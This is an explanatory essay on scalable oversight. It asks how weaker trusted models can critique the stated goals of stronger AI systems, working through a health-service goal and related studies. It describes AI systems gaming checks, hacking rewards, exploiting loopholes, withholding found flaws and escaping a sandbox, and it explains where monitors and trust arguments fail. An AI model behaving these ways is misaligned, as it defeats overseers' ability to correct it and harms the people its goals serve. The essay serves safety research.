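# Using weaker trusted AI models to critique the stated goals of stronger systems

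## What is a weaker trusted model asked to do when it critiques a stronger system's goals?

In a proposed safety check for advanced AI, developers give a stronger system's stated goal to a less capable model that they have better reason to trust, and ask it to search for harmful consequences that people have missed. The stated goal is the system's own description, in ordinary language, of what it is trying to achieve. The check is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that aim to let weaker supervisors reliably judge the work of stronger systems.

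Suppose a powerful AI system runs a country's health service and tells its operators that its goal is to "reduce the number of days people spend ill, as recorded by the health service". Suppose too that its plans really do aim at this and it has no hidden purpose. There is then no deception to worry about, but nobody has yet worked out what the country would look like if the system succeeded completely. Recorded illness could fall, for instance, without people becoming any healthier.

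The weaker model is asked to find dangerous implications of the stronger system's stated goal, meaning harmful outcomes that would count as success under that goal or that pursuing it would bring about.

### Why a sincere goal can still be unsafe

The health-service goal scores outcomes and leaves the means open. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call such objectives consequentialist and contrast them with objectives that score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to copy what people do. In their model, a designer has preferences $r^*$ that are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises a proxy $\hat{r}$ instead. The designer's message to the agent is $k$ bits long, so the proxy carries at most $k$ bits of information about the real preferences ($k \geq I(r^*; \hat{r})$). Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently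 capable agent needs an impractically large number of bits before maximising the proxy is safe. With fewer bits, the result is catastrophic, meaning that expected value falls below a threshold no higher than the best value achievable by a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's preferences.

Oddly, this means that an agent's incompetence limits the harm it does. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing or acts at random, the grid carries on much as before, because it takes skill to get even a harmful change accepted.

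Fourteen words about days of illness contain few bits of information, but a language model would read them with a great deal of background knowledge about what people want, so the system has more to go on than the sentence's length suggests. The theorem also assumes an agent that fully maximises its objective, whereas a real health system might pursue its goal less single-mindedly. A milder form of the problem appears in current models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based test environments, and found that frontier models with no training on the tasks systematically scored well on the visible reward while doing worse on hidden safety objectives.

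Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, is less worried about the wording. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he thinks that writing instructions that rule out rogue behaviour may be fairly easy compared with getting the system to follow them. That may well be right, but such instructions could still allow other kinds of harm. The health system could do a lot of damage to patients without ever evading its overseers or grabbing power.

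### The critic's job

A critic looks for specific flaws in a goal and describes them. For the health-service goal, a useful critic would name an outcome, explain why it satisfies the wording, and identify who it would hurt. People can then examine the claim, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

The same weak model could also label data for the health service, marking thousands of sample decisions as good or bad so that developers can train the stronger system on those labels. Or it could act as a judge, reading the goal and returning "safe" or "unsafe". A one-word verdict includes no reasoning to examine, and "unsafe" alone gives little guidance to whoever has to rewrite the goal.

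The trusted model could instead be asked to do trusted monitoring, which means watching what a stronger, less trusted model does and flagging suspicious actions. This gives it specific events to judge. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment that should have contained them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, which was the worst of the harm.

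A critic of goals reads the stated goal before the health system has cancelled any appointments, so it has to foresee actions that nobody has taken. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict harm from an agent's behaviour, a task somewhere between judging goals and judging actions. One part of the benchmark cuts off the record before the first explicitly harmful step. Human participants did well, with an average score of 0.907, but every model and method in the study had difficulty. Larger models from the same open-source family generally did better, which is not encouraging for a method that relies on small ones. The models tested could also read the agent's earlier behaviour, which a goal statement doesn't provide.

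To critique a stronger system's goals, a weaker model needs much less than the ability to predict the system's specific actions precisely and consistently. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that people cannot make such predictions about a superintelligent system. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But the paper also notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win, even though they did not know which move it would make on a given turn.

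So a critic can ask what the health service's records would look like at the end and ignore how the system got them there. This helps the critic spot harm in the end state, but it helps much less with harm done along the way, because a more capable system may find a route that the critic could not have thought of.

### What "trusted" means

A trusted model is one that people have good reason to believe is not working against them. It may still unintentionally miss every flaw in the stronger system's goal.

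A weaker model can be a useful critic even when the stronger one is sincere and could examine its own goal. A system that sincerely wants fewer recorded days of illness has some reason to keep quiet about anything that would lead people to change that goal. Ordinary training may add to this reluctance. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. The same article mentions users of Claude Opus 4.5 who found glaring problems that the model had failed to flag but identified immediately when asked. Some of the benefit of a separate critic may therefore come simply from someone asking about problems.

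A critic's trustworthiness matters because the easiest way for it to sabotage a review is to leave out a flaw it found. Its report would then be the same as that of a critic that found nothing.

People can trust a model because they have evidence about its motives or because it is unable to do harm. Evidence about motives would be the better ground, but there is little of it. The blog post *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* gives the usual definition of a trusted model, one for which people have strong evidence that it isn't coherently pursuing long-term misaligned goals. But the post also says that this evidence consists mostly of arguments that the model couldn't scheme very well if it tried, which concern its ability to do harm.

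*Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, a post from the GPT-4 period, describes how to test whether a model is incapable of deceiving its overseers. Developers quiz the model on strategies for turning against its overseers and on its own situation, such as how its training works or how much of its code a human reads before running it. A model that does badly even after training on such questions is very unlikely to be carrying out that kind of deception. The more capable a model is, the less confident anyone can be that it is incapable of deceit, so a developer who relies on this test ends up trusting only its less capable models. Trusting a critic on these grounds therefore brings a capability gap, which is how much more able the examined system is than its critic, either in general or at the task in question.

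Even a model's inability to cause severe harm is hard to establish. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers judged the main claim broader than its support. They also objected that a model capable of stealth but unaware of its own situation could still cause severe harm, because the text it is working from might supply the missing information. A goal critic needs less access than a model working inside a company's systems, since it only has to read a statement and write a reply. If developers give it no other access, it loses most ways of causing severe harm, but it could still withhold criticism.

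### Why give the job to a model

A committee could read the health-service goal in a few seconds, but working out everything its fourteen words permit would take time. The possibilities span prescribing, record-keeping, hospital budgets and employment law, and few people know all of those fields. A language model has been trained on some text about each of them and can work through the possibilities without getting bored.

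*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. The study gave twelve frontier models more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values, far more than a committee would read. It found principles that contradict each other and passages that models interpret differently. Scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times the rate of specification violations, so disagreement helped locate gaps in the text. However, the study did not use weaker models to critique stronger ones, and a contradiction between two principles may be easier to notice than a harmful outcome that a single clear sentence allows.

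Cost is a weaker reason to use a trusted model as the critic than it looks. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* describes human reviewers as expensive and slow, and trusted models as extremely cheap. That comparison holds, but trusted models may not be cheaper or faster than stronger models. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 is both cheaper and faster than the older Opus 4. In any case, a critic of goals can be slow, because a goal statement needs another review only when someone changes it or a better critic becomes available. Monitoring has to keep up with whatever a system does, and OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

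### From 2018 to present practice

Two proposals from 2018 set the pattern, both with a human in mind as the weak party. Amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, strengthens a weak overseer by letting it split a question among many helpers. In debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts later research, from 2022 and 2024, showing that critiques written by models help human evaluators find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team stated its aim of building an automated researcher, roughly as able as a human, to do alignment work.

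AI companies now depend on models to supervise other models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' strategy is some version of character training, scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring, and that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then uses a reviewing model and an investigating agent, and ends with human responders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external deployments.

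This shows that developers will hand supervision to models, but not that they will choose weak, trusted ones. *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* argues that companies will mostly monitor with the best model they have, checking it with staged temptations, because proving a model trustworthy takes more effort. The paper is also about monitoring actions, and none of these accounts describes a routine search of a system's stated goals for dangerous implications.

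### What kind of evidence exists

No published study appears to have directly tested how well weaker models find flaws in the goals of stronger systems. To do so, researchers would collect goals stated by stronger systems, establish each goal's dangerous implications by some independent means, and give the goals to weaker models at several capability gaps. They would then measure the share of real flaws that each critic reports (its recall) and the share of sound goals in which it reports a flaw (its false alarm rate). The existing evidence comes from related tasks, and it applies to critiquing goals only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

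Some indirect evidence suggests that weak criticism can help a stronger party. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticised a stronger model's answers and the stronger model revised them. The critiques helped on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, even though the weaker model alone solved 40% at the first attempt and the stronger one 71.67%. When the researchers deliberately passed on the worst critiques, the benefit had vanished by the time the stronger model had 16 attempts. The stronger model decided what to do with each criticism in this study. With the health-service goal, people have to sort good objections from bad ones, and they may be worse at it.

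*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines whether people can predict which flaw a system will exploit. It studied training in which one language model grades another's answers and the grades are the only reward. Before training, the researchers measured how often each kind of bad answer fooled the grader and how prone the model was to produce it. Predictions made beforehand correctly identified the winning loophole in three of four test runs, while the grader's error rates alone identified it in none. This suggests that a model critiquing a stronger system's goals should consider both how the goals are worded and what the system is inclined to try, since those inclinations may determine which dangerous implication matters most.

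The closest thing to direct evidence concerns code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies the automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Such a check resembles a stated goal because it is a written criterion of success that an agent can satisfy without doing what anyone wanted. A fixed weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, searched for ways to cheat each check, repaired the check, and searched again, for up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then tried to cheat the repaired checks.

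On 102 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts before the repairs and 12.1% after. Much of that drop came from isolating the checker from the agent's workspace, which lowered the rate to 30.1% before the weaker model had repaired anything. When Opus 5 could read the checking code, isolation lowered the rate only from 99.3% to 96.1%, and the weaker model's repairs then lowered it to 63.1%. More rounds helped, with diminishing returns, as the rate was 76.8% after two rounds and 67.0% after ten. Letting the weaker model read the checking code during its own search also helped. Without that access, Opus 5's final rate of successful cheating was 91.2%. Repairs made without safeguards for legitimate solutions cut honest success from 93.1% to 71.2%, a problem similar to false alarms.

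A system that understands its own goal is more like the attacker that can read the code, so 63.1% is the more relevant figure. On 71.6% of the tasks, at least one of Opus 5's attempts still succeeded. These numbers measure what a stronger model could exploit after the repairs, not recall, and they come from a narrow set of model pairings. The weaker model also had a large advantage over a critic of goals, because it could try each cheat and see whether the check passed. A critic can't run a national health service repeatedly to find out what the wording of its goal allows.

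## Which flaws in a stated goal can a less capable model find?

A critic that cannot test a goal has to find the goal's flaws by reading and thinking, and some flaws take far more thought than others. The health-service goal ("reduce the number of days people spend ill, as recorded by the health service") has some flaws that anyone could spot in the wording and others that take some knowledge of medicine to find. It probably also has flaws that nobody will see until a very capable system exploits them.

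The worst flaw in the wording is that a death ends a person's days of illness. Suppose a man with heart failure would otherwise live another eight years and be recorded as ill on 200 days of each year. Curing him would lower the country's total by 1,600 days, but so would letting him die tomorrow, which is much cheaper. A critic can see this without medical training by checking what is being counted. The phrase "as recorded" is just as easy to criticize, since deleting records would immediately lower the total.

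Other flaws depend on how a health service works. Doctors record an illness when they diagnose it, so anything that makes diagnosis harder lowers the recorded total, such as longer waits for appointments or a higher blood-sugar threshold for diabetes. Screening raises the total in a less obvious way. If a scan finds a slow cancer three years before the patient would have noticed symptoms, she spends three more years on record as ill, even if early treatment saves her life. A system pursuing the goal therefore has a reason to end screening programmes, and a critic that knew little about screening would probably miss this flaw.

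The hardest flaws to find involve strategies that only a more capable system would devise. Suppose the system discovers that a cheap migraine drug also dulls the early symptoms of heart disease and several cancers, an effect that takes years to appear and that no trial has lasted long enough to reveal. It recommends the drug widely. Recorded illness falls, because people have fewer migraines and feel well for years before dying within days of their first diagnosis. No critic could have named the drug beforehand, because nobody knew about the effect until the system found it.

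A person could foresee any example that a person can write down, so the migraine drug is only a stand-in for the flaws that are truly out of reach. It also shows that the boundary of what a weak critic can find is blurred. A fairly weak critic might point out that the goal favours anything that hides symptoms, which covers the drug without naming it. That warning would help if people could use it to rewrite the goal.

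### Contradictions, ambiguity and loopholes

Weak models should do best at finding flaws in the wording, partly because disagreement among a group of models can expose a bad rule even if none of them has good judgment. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* relies on this. The study gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict. For each scenario, the researchers had a model score every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the competing values, and they measured disagreement by the spread of the scores.

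Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains them to follow one published specification. Training should push all five towards the same answer when the specification settles a case. If it doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself, each model relies on its own tendencies and the answers diverge. Researchers can detect the flaw from this disagreement, even if no model notices it. The approach is related to query by committee, an older machine-learning technique that treats disagreement among models as a sign of uncertainty.

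Because scattered answers might only mean that some of the models are badly trained, the researchers counted the scenarios in which all five models broke the specification. They reasoned that if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that keeps them. This happened in 1.1% of random scenarios and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers sorted scenarios into finer bands, the rate rose from 0.7% at low disagreement to 9.7% at high disagreement, which is the source of the figure of 5 to 13 times. In one case, a user asked for information that could serve either research or harm, so answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

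Even in the top band, about nine in ten scenarios had at least one acceptable answer, so disagreement is mostly useful for choosing which scenarios people should check. The count of violations is also rough, because the three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Models can also all break the same rule. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement between models would have missed this case. It could also miss a flaw in the health-service goal. A literal reading of that goal favours withdrawing a drug that keeps chronically ill people alive, while a charitable reading favours paying for it. If reviewers asked several models whether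 the goal favours paying for the drug, disagreement would show that the wording needs revising. But models with similar training may all read the goal charitably, and their answers would then not reveal the literal reading.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to repair rules as well as to find bad ones. A panel of models applied rules to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, and the researchers revised ambiguous rules to reduce the disagreement. The panel's judgements became significantly more consistent. This is useful, but a panel can also become consistent by settling on the same bad reading. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 plays a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through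 inaction. When it hears of a deadly virus outside, it locks a couple in the lift for their own protection. A panel might agree unanimously that the law required this.

Loopholes are harder to find than contradictions, because finding one requires thinking of a second reading. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models an incentive to look for such readings. In one experiment, a model was told to keep as many of its objects as possible while still complying with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Handing over one object complies with the literal request but gives the user less than they meant. Llama-3.1-70B did this in 318 of 480 trials.

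Another experiment used tax laws and card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on where the reader puts the brackets. The researchers tested each rule twice, swapping the payoffs the second time. A model that always bracketed the same way would average 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, so only a model that switched to the reading that benefited it could consistently score higher. The last experiment used 36 short stories, including one about a worker who is told to put "some paper" in the printer and adds one sheet.

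Stronger models tended to exploit more loopholes, but not consistently. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family gave away fewer objects and won more points in the card game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the brackets more often than any other model, though far from every time, and did not use the "some" loophole. Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly did not exploit loopholes. Models rarely missed a loophole because they misunderstood the user. Even Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model always interpreted "some" as more than one.

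A critic also has to work out what people meant and then find a reading that fits their words but not their intent. These experiments suggest that weak models do the first easily but often fail at the second. The experiments may understate what weak models would find as critics, because they measured whether a model used a loophole, not whether it would report one. A model that handed over ten rings may have noticed that it could hand over fewer and chosen not to. All the models tested are also well behind those in use in late 2026, so a trusted model today may easily find such loopholes, including counting a death as a success, which is not much more obscure than taking "some" to mean one.

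### Flaws that take knowledge of the field

The energy-grid example from Marklund and colleagues has a flaw much like the diabetes threshold. The coding agent's objective combines the number of power cuts with whether its code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and protective equipment shuts down part of the grid. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Anyone who knows why grids shut down could predict this, but a critic that attributed most power cuts to storms would have no reason to check the sensors.

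Language models have considerable medical knowledge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a model on 300 clinical texts, of which 156 contained a single error that physicians had labelled. The model had no patient record to check the texts against, so it had to rely on this knowledge. It caught 51.3% of the faulty texts at a false alarm rate of 10%. Finding the screening flaw requires more of this knowledge than judging a false statement on the page, because the goal contains no false statement and the critic has to work out how a health service would respond to it.

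Knowledge can also mislead a model. In the tax experiment, Choi and colleagues asked models whether the government would prefer the client to pay more tax or less. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer, "more", 62% of the time, while the 72-billion-parameter model gave it less than 4% of the time. The models' reasoning contained arguments about the wider economy, including the Laffer curve, the idea that high tax rates can reduce revenue. A goal critic could reject a good objection through similar reasoning. For example, a critic that knows doctors sometimes diagnose illnesses that would never have caused trouble might decide that making diagnosis harder is an improvement.

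### What the goal leaves out

Most of these flaws are omissions. The health-service goal, for example, includes no requirement that patients stay alive or that doctors keep looking for disease. This is a problem for the proposal because language models are much worse at finding what is missing from a text than what is wrong with it.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed this weakness in a very simple task. The researchers gave models a document and a copy with some lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of reported items that are correct. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead, all three models they tried scored at least 86%. They suggest that this is because a language model's attention mechanism links pieces of text to one another, and there is nothing to link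 to in a gap. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be much better at comparing two texts side by side, but the weakness has appeared again in harder tasks.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four model judges whether the answer followed. The judges passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95.3%. It flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact but only 2.0% of intact solutions, so it was not simply approving everything. One of the smaller judges answered "valid" for 148 of 150 items, so its pass rate is poor evidence about omissions in particular.

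The 95.3% figure probably overstates the problem. The judges had to say whether the answer followed, so passing a solution is defensible if a reader can easily fill in the missing step. Passing a goal with a missing clause is harder to defend, because a system that pursues the goal as written has no reason to fill it in.

The main experiment by Fox and colleagues is a better guide, because some of the omissions it tested could be fatal, such as leaving out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Model judges compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The researchers made each faulty note by editing a clean one and counted how often a judge scored the faulty version lower, with ties counting as half. Across eight judge designs, the figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered content but 50% to 63% for omissions, where 50% is chance. Doctors may not share this weakness.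 In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

A larger reviewer is somewhat better at finding errors and omissions, but it can also propose wrong additions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models on correcting lists of words that fit a given meaning. The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71% of the wrong words that the researchers had planted and restored 10% of the correct words they had removed. The 72-billion-parameter model caught 86% and restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five wrong additions for every list that was already complete. The paper also points out that any reviewer, human or machine, can judge only the candidates it thinks of, even if it judges each one perfectly. It may notice a particular omission, but it cannot certify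 that nothing is missing without some independent guarantee of completeness.

A critic of a stated goal is in one respect worse off than the critics in these experiments. Each experiment had a complete version somewhere, such as the original document or the transcript. A complete version of a goal would have to cover everything people care about, and nobody has written that down.

In another respect the critic is better off, because it can ask what would happen if the system succeeded instead of asking whether anything is missing. It could then find the missing clause through a specific bad outcome, such as a patient's death lowering total recorded illness. Fox and colleagues found that a similar change helped their judges. When a model had room to reason and first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note, it caught 36.9% of omissions with a false alarm rate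 of 6.2%. The best of the original scoring designs had caught 8.3% with a false alarm rate of 6.5%. A critic of the health-service goal could list things people would hate to lose, such as survival or accurate diagnosis, and ask whether each could get worse while recorded illness fell.

The evidence on omissions is therefore a strong reason not to ask a weak model whether a goal is complete, but a weaker reason to doubt its descriptions of specific outcomes. Still, the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions, even though it had a transcript to base its list on.

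### The same goal in abler hands

How much harm a flaw in a goal does depends on how capable the system pursuing it is. Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One behaves randomly, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random objective, so it does everything it can to reach outcomes that may look nothing like the world people know. Neither robot has any information about what people want, but the superintelligent one is good at achieving its objective.

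Their main theorem puts a number on how much an objective has to convey before a fully capable agent can pursue it safely. Let $V^\dagger$ be the value below which a result counts as catastrophic. Let $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true value that results when a capable agent maximises the best objective that contains no information about people's preferences. Both are close to zero in the situations the authors have in mind. To stay at or above the threshold, the objective $\hat{r}$ must carry at least this much information about the real preferences $r^*$:

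$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{KL}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

Here $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and $d_{KL}$ measures how different two such coins are. This factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other factor involves $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, the average chance that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ could bring it about. The agent may be unable to reach the one safe outcome a designer describes, so the objective also has to cover fallbacks. If the most attainable outcome is reachable one time in a million, the objective needs roughly a million fallbacks.

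The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2 = 0.01$ and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get impractical amounts by supposing that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

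The theorem also assumes that developers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment and never update it, that people care only about outcomes, and that what they value is independent of what is attainable. The hardest assumption to accept is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad can infer nothing about a similar one. In reality, a system that learns that people don't want patients in one city to die can infer something about the next city. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still treats the groups as independent. The paper argues that the bound would stay large, because a group of similar outcomes may be hardly more attainable than any one of its members. That seems doubtful for a group as broad as "the patients are still alive". The theorem strongly supports the claim that competence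 can turn a harmless objective into a catastrophic one, but gives much weaker support for the claim that it usually will.

The paper's "Goldilocks' Law" concerns agents that developers deliberately limit. However few bits the designer can send, there is some objective that leads to better results than an uninformed agent would achieve, provided that the agent optimises it only to a limited degree and that some uninformed behaviour turns out better than the rest. This suggests how the health-service goal could mislead people. A less capable system would reduce recorded illness mainly through vaccination and faster treatment, because those are the methods it knows. After several years of good results, people would have good reason to think the goal was sound, and they might give it unchanged to a much more capable successor.

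Experiments with current models give some support to the link between competence and exploitation. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model had to summarise an article, but the file was empty and the automatic check covered only the answer's format. Some models invented a summary. They also compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model and a version given further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The further training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%, partly because the earlier versions sometimes could not get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

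Whether a model exploits a flaw depends on more than its ability, though. Among the frontier models in the same study, Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often and the Claude models least. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicted which kind of bad answer a model would exploit first by multiplying the model's inclination to give each kind by the grader's rate of accepting it. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the grader's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in only 6. The researchers had planted the bad habits in these small models, so the predictions may be less accurate outside the laboratory.

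Exploitation in that study occurred only on hard problems, where honest answers rarely earned a reward. A goal of reducing chronic disease could invite the same behavior, because curing the disease is hard and changing how doctors record it is easy. The measure also predicted only which loophole came first. In several runs, training later replaced that loophole with another that the grader accepted more often, so a critic that correctly predicts the first thing a system will try may still miss what it ends up doing.

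A critic that tests the health-service goal by imagining itself in charge is testing it against a system only as capable as itself. It will think of deleted records and long waits for appointments, but it may well miss the migraine drug. Similarly, after a weaker model had repaired the flaws it found in the automatic checks that Zeng and colleagues studied, a stronger model could often still cheat.

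## Is finding a flaw easier than writing a sound goal?

A weak critic has one large advantage over the person who wrote the goal, because it can refute the wording with a single plan that satisfies it and hurts people, while the writer needs wording that holds up against every plan the health system might produce. For example, a plan to let the man with heart failure die is enough to refute the goal of reducing recorded days of illness. The critic doesn't need to be able to run a hospital or suggest a better goal.

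Checking a counterexample can also be much easier than reviewing the goal from scratch. People need to confirm that the system could carry out the plan, and that the plan would score well but have a bad outcome. This takes seconds when the outcome is a patient's death. The objection about cancer screening takes longer, because someone has to judge whether the extra years on record outweigh the illness that early treatment prevents, and two epidemiologists might well disagree. Some questions never get easier, such as how to solve climate change, an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). It may raise complex economic questions whose answers depend on predictions about climate change.

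### What a critic's silence covers

Let $\Pi_S$ be the set of plans that the strong system could find, and $A$ the set of outcomes that people could accept. A goal $g$ is acceptable only if every plan in $\Pi_S$ that scores well leads to an outcome in $A$:

$$\forall \pi \in \Pi_S:\quad \text{score}_g(\pi) \geq \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{outcome}(\pi) \in A$$

Here $\tau$ is the score above which the system might adopt a plan. The condition is slightly too strict, since the system will carry out only one plan and may pick a harmless one, but nobody knows in advance which one it will pick.

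One harmful, high-scoring plan makes the condition false, but the critic searches a smaller set of plans, $\Pi_C$. If it judges every plan in that set correctly and reports nothing, then $\Pi_C$ contains no counterexample. The plans in $\Pi_S$ outside $\Pi_C$ remain unexamined. The critic can cover more of them by objecting to a whole kind of plan, but it still has to identify that kind.

Saunders and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Refuting an answer resembles a problem in the class NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check. Producing an answer that has no recognisable critique belongs to the class one level higher, which most theorists believe is harder. This supports the idea that refuting a goal is easier than writing a sound one, although these classes describe worst cases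 and real goals may be easier. Because only recognisable critiques count, a flawed goal could pass if people cannot follow any of the valid critiques of it.

### Finding one flaw and finding them all

Suppose, for illustration, that the health-service goal has five dangerous implications and that a critic has a 70% chance of spotting each one, independently of the others. The critic would find at least one of them 99.8% of the time ($1 - 0.3^5$), but all five only 17% of the time ($0.7^5$).

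The first figure matters most if people only want to know whether to reject the goal. Usually they want a goal they can use, so they will rewrite this one and submit it again. Suppose the rewrite removes every flaw the critic reported and adds no new ones, and the critic misses the same flaws again. The critic will then report nothing, but the goal will still have at least one dangerous implication 83% of the time.

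The independence assumption is also unrealistic. A critic that doesn't consider how illnesses get recorded would miss the longer waits, the higher diabetes threshold and the end of screening together. The table keeps the chance of spotting each implication at 70% and changes only how correlated the misses are. In the middle row, the critic has a 25% chance of lacking an idea it needs to spot any of the five implications, and otherwise has a 93.3% chance of spotting each one.

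| How the misses are related | Finds at least one | Finds all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.8% | 17% |
| 25% chance of a shared blind spot | 75% | 53% |
| All or nothing | 70% | 70% |

The critic finds 3.5 implications on average in every row. But with the shared blind spot, it misses all of them about a hundred times as often as when the misses are independent. The shared blind spot also makes a complete list more likely, though people reading the report can't tell a complete list from a partial one.

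Adding critics helps if they overlook different things. Three independent critics, each with a 70% chance of finding each implication, would together find all five 87% of the time. Three critics with identical blind spots would find all five only 17% of the time, the same as one critic. Models from the same family may be closer to the second case. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the kinds of mistakes that models of different sizes made on mathematics problems. The mix of mistakes was similar across Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and across Llama models of different sizes. This doesn't measure how much the models' blind spots overlap, because two models can make similar kinds of mistakes on different problems, but it is a reason to choose critics from different families.

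### Spotting a flaw and explaining it

Early experiments tested whether model-written critiques could help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to write misleading summaries of short texts, each with a subtle flaw, and to record the flaw. Other contractors then looked for problems, and found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so the critiques weren't simply leading them to complain more.

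The same study tested whether models could explain the flaws they could spot. The researchers took pairs of answers from a model and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used critiques the model wrote, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something it doesn't put into words. The first method did better on summaries, by about the same margin for large models as for small ones. It also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

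A critic of goals could therefore detect that something is wrong with the health-service goal and still fail to name an outcome that people can check. Some of this gap may come from superficial clues, though. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often have flaws, in which case it has no hidden insight to explain.

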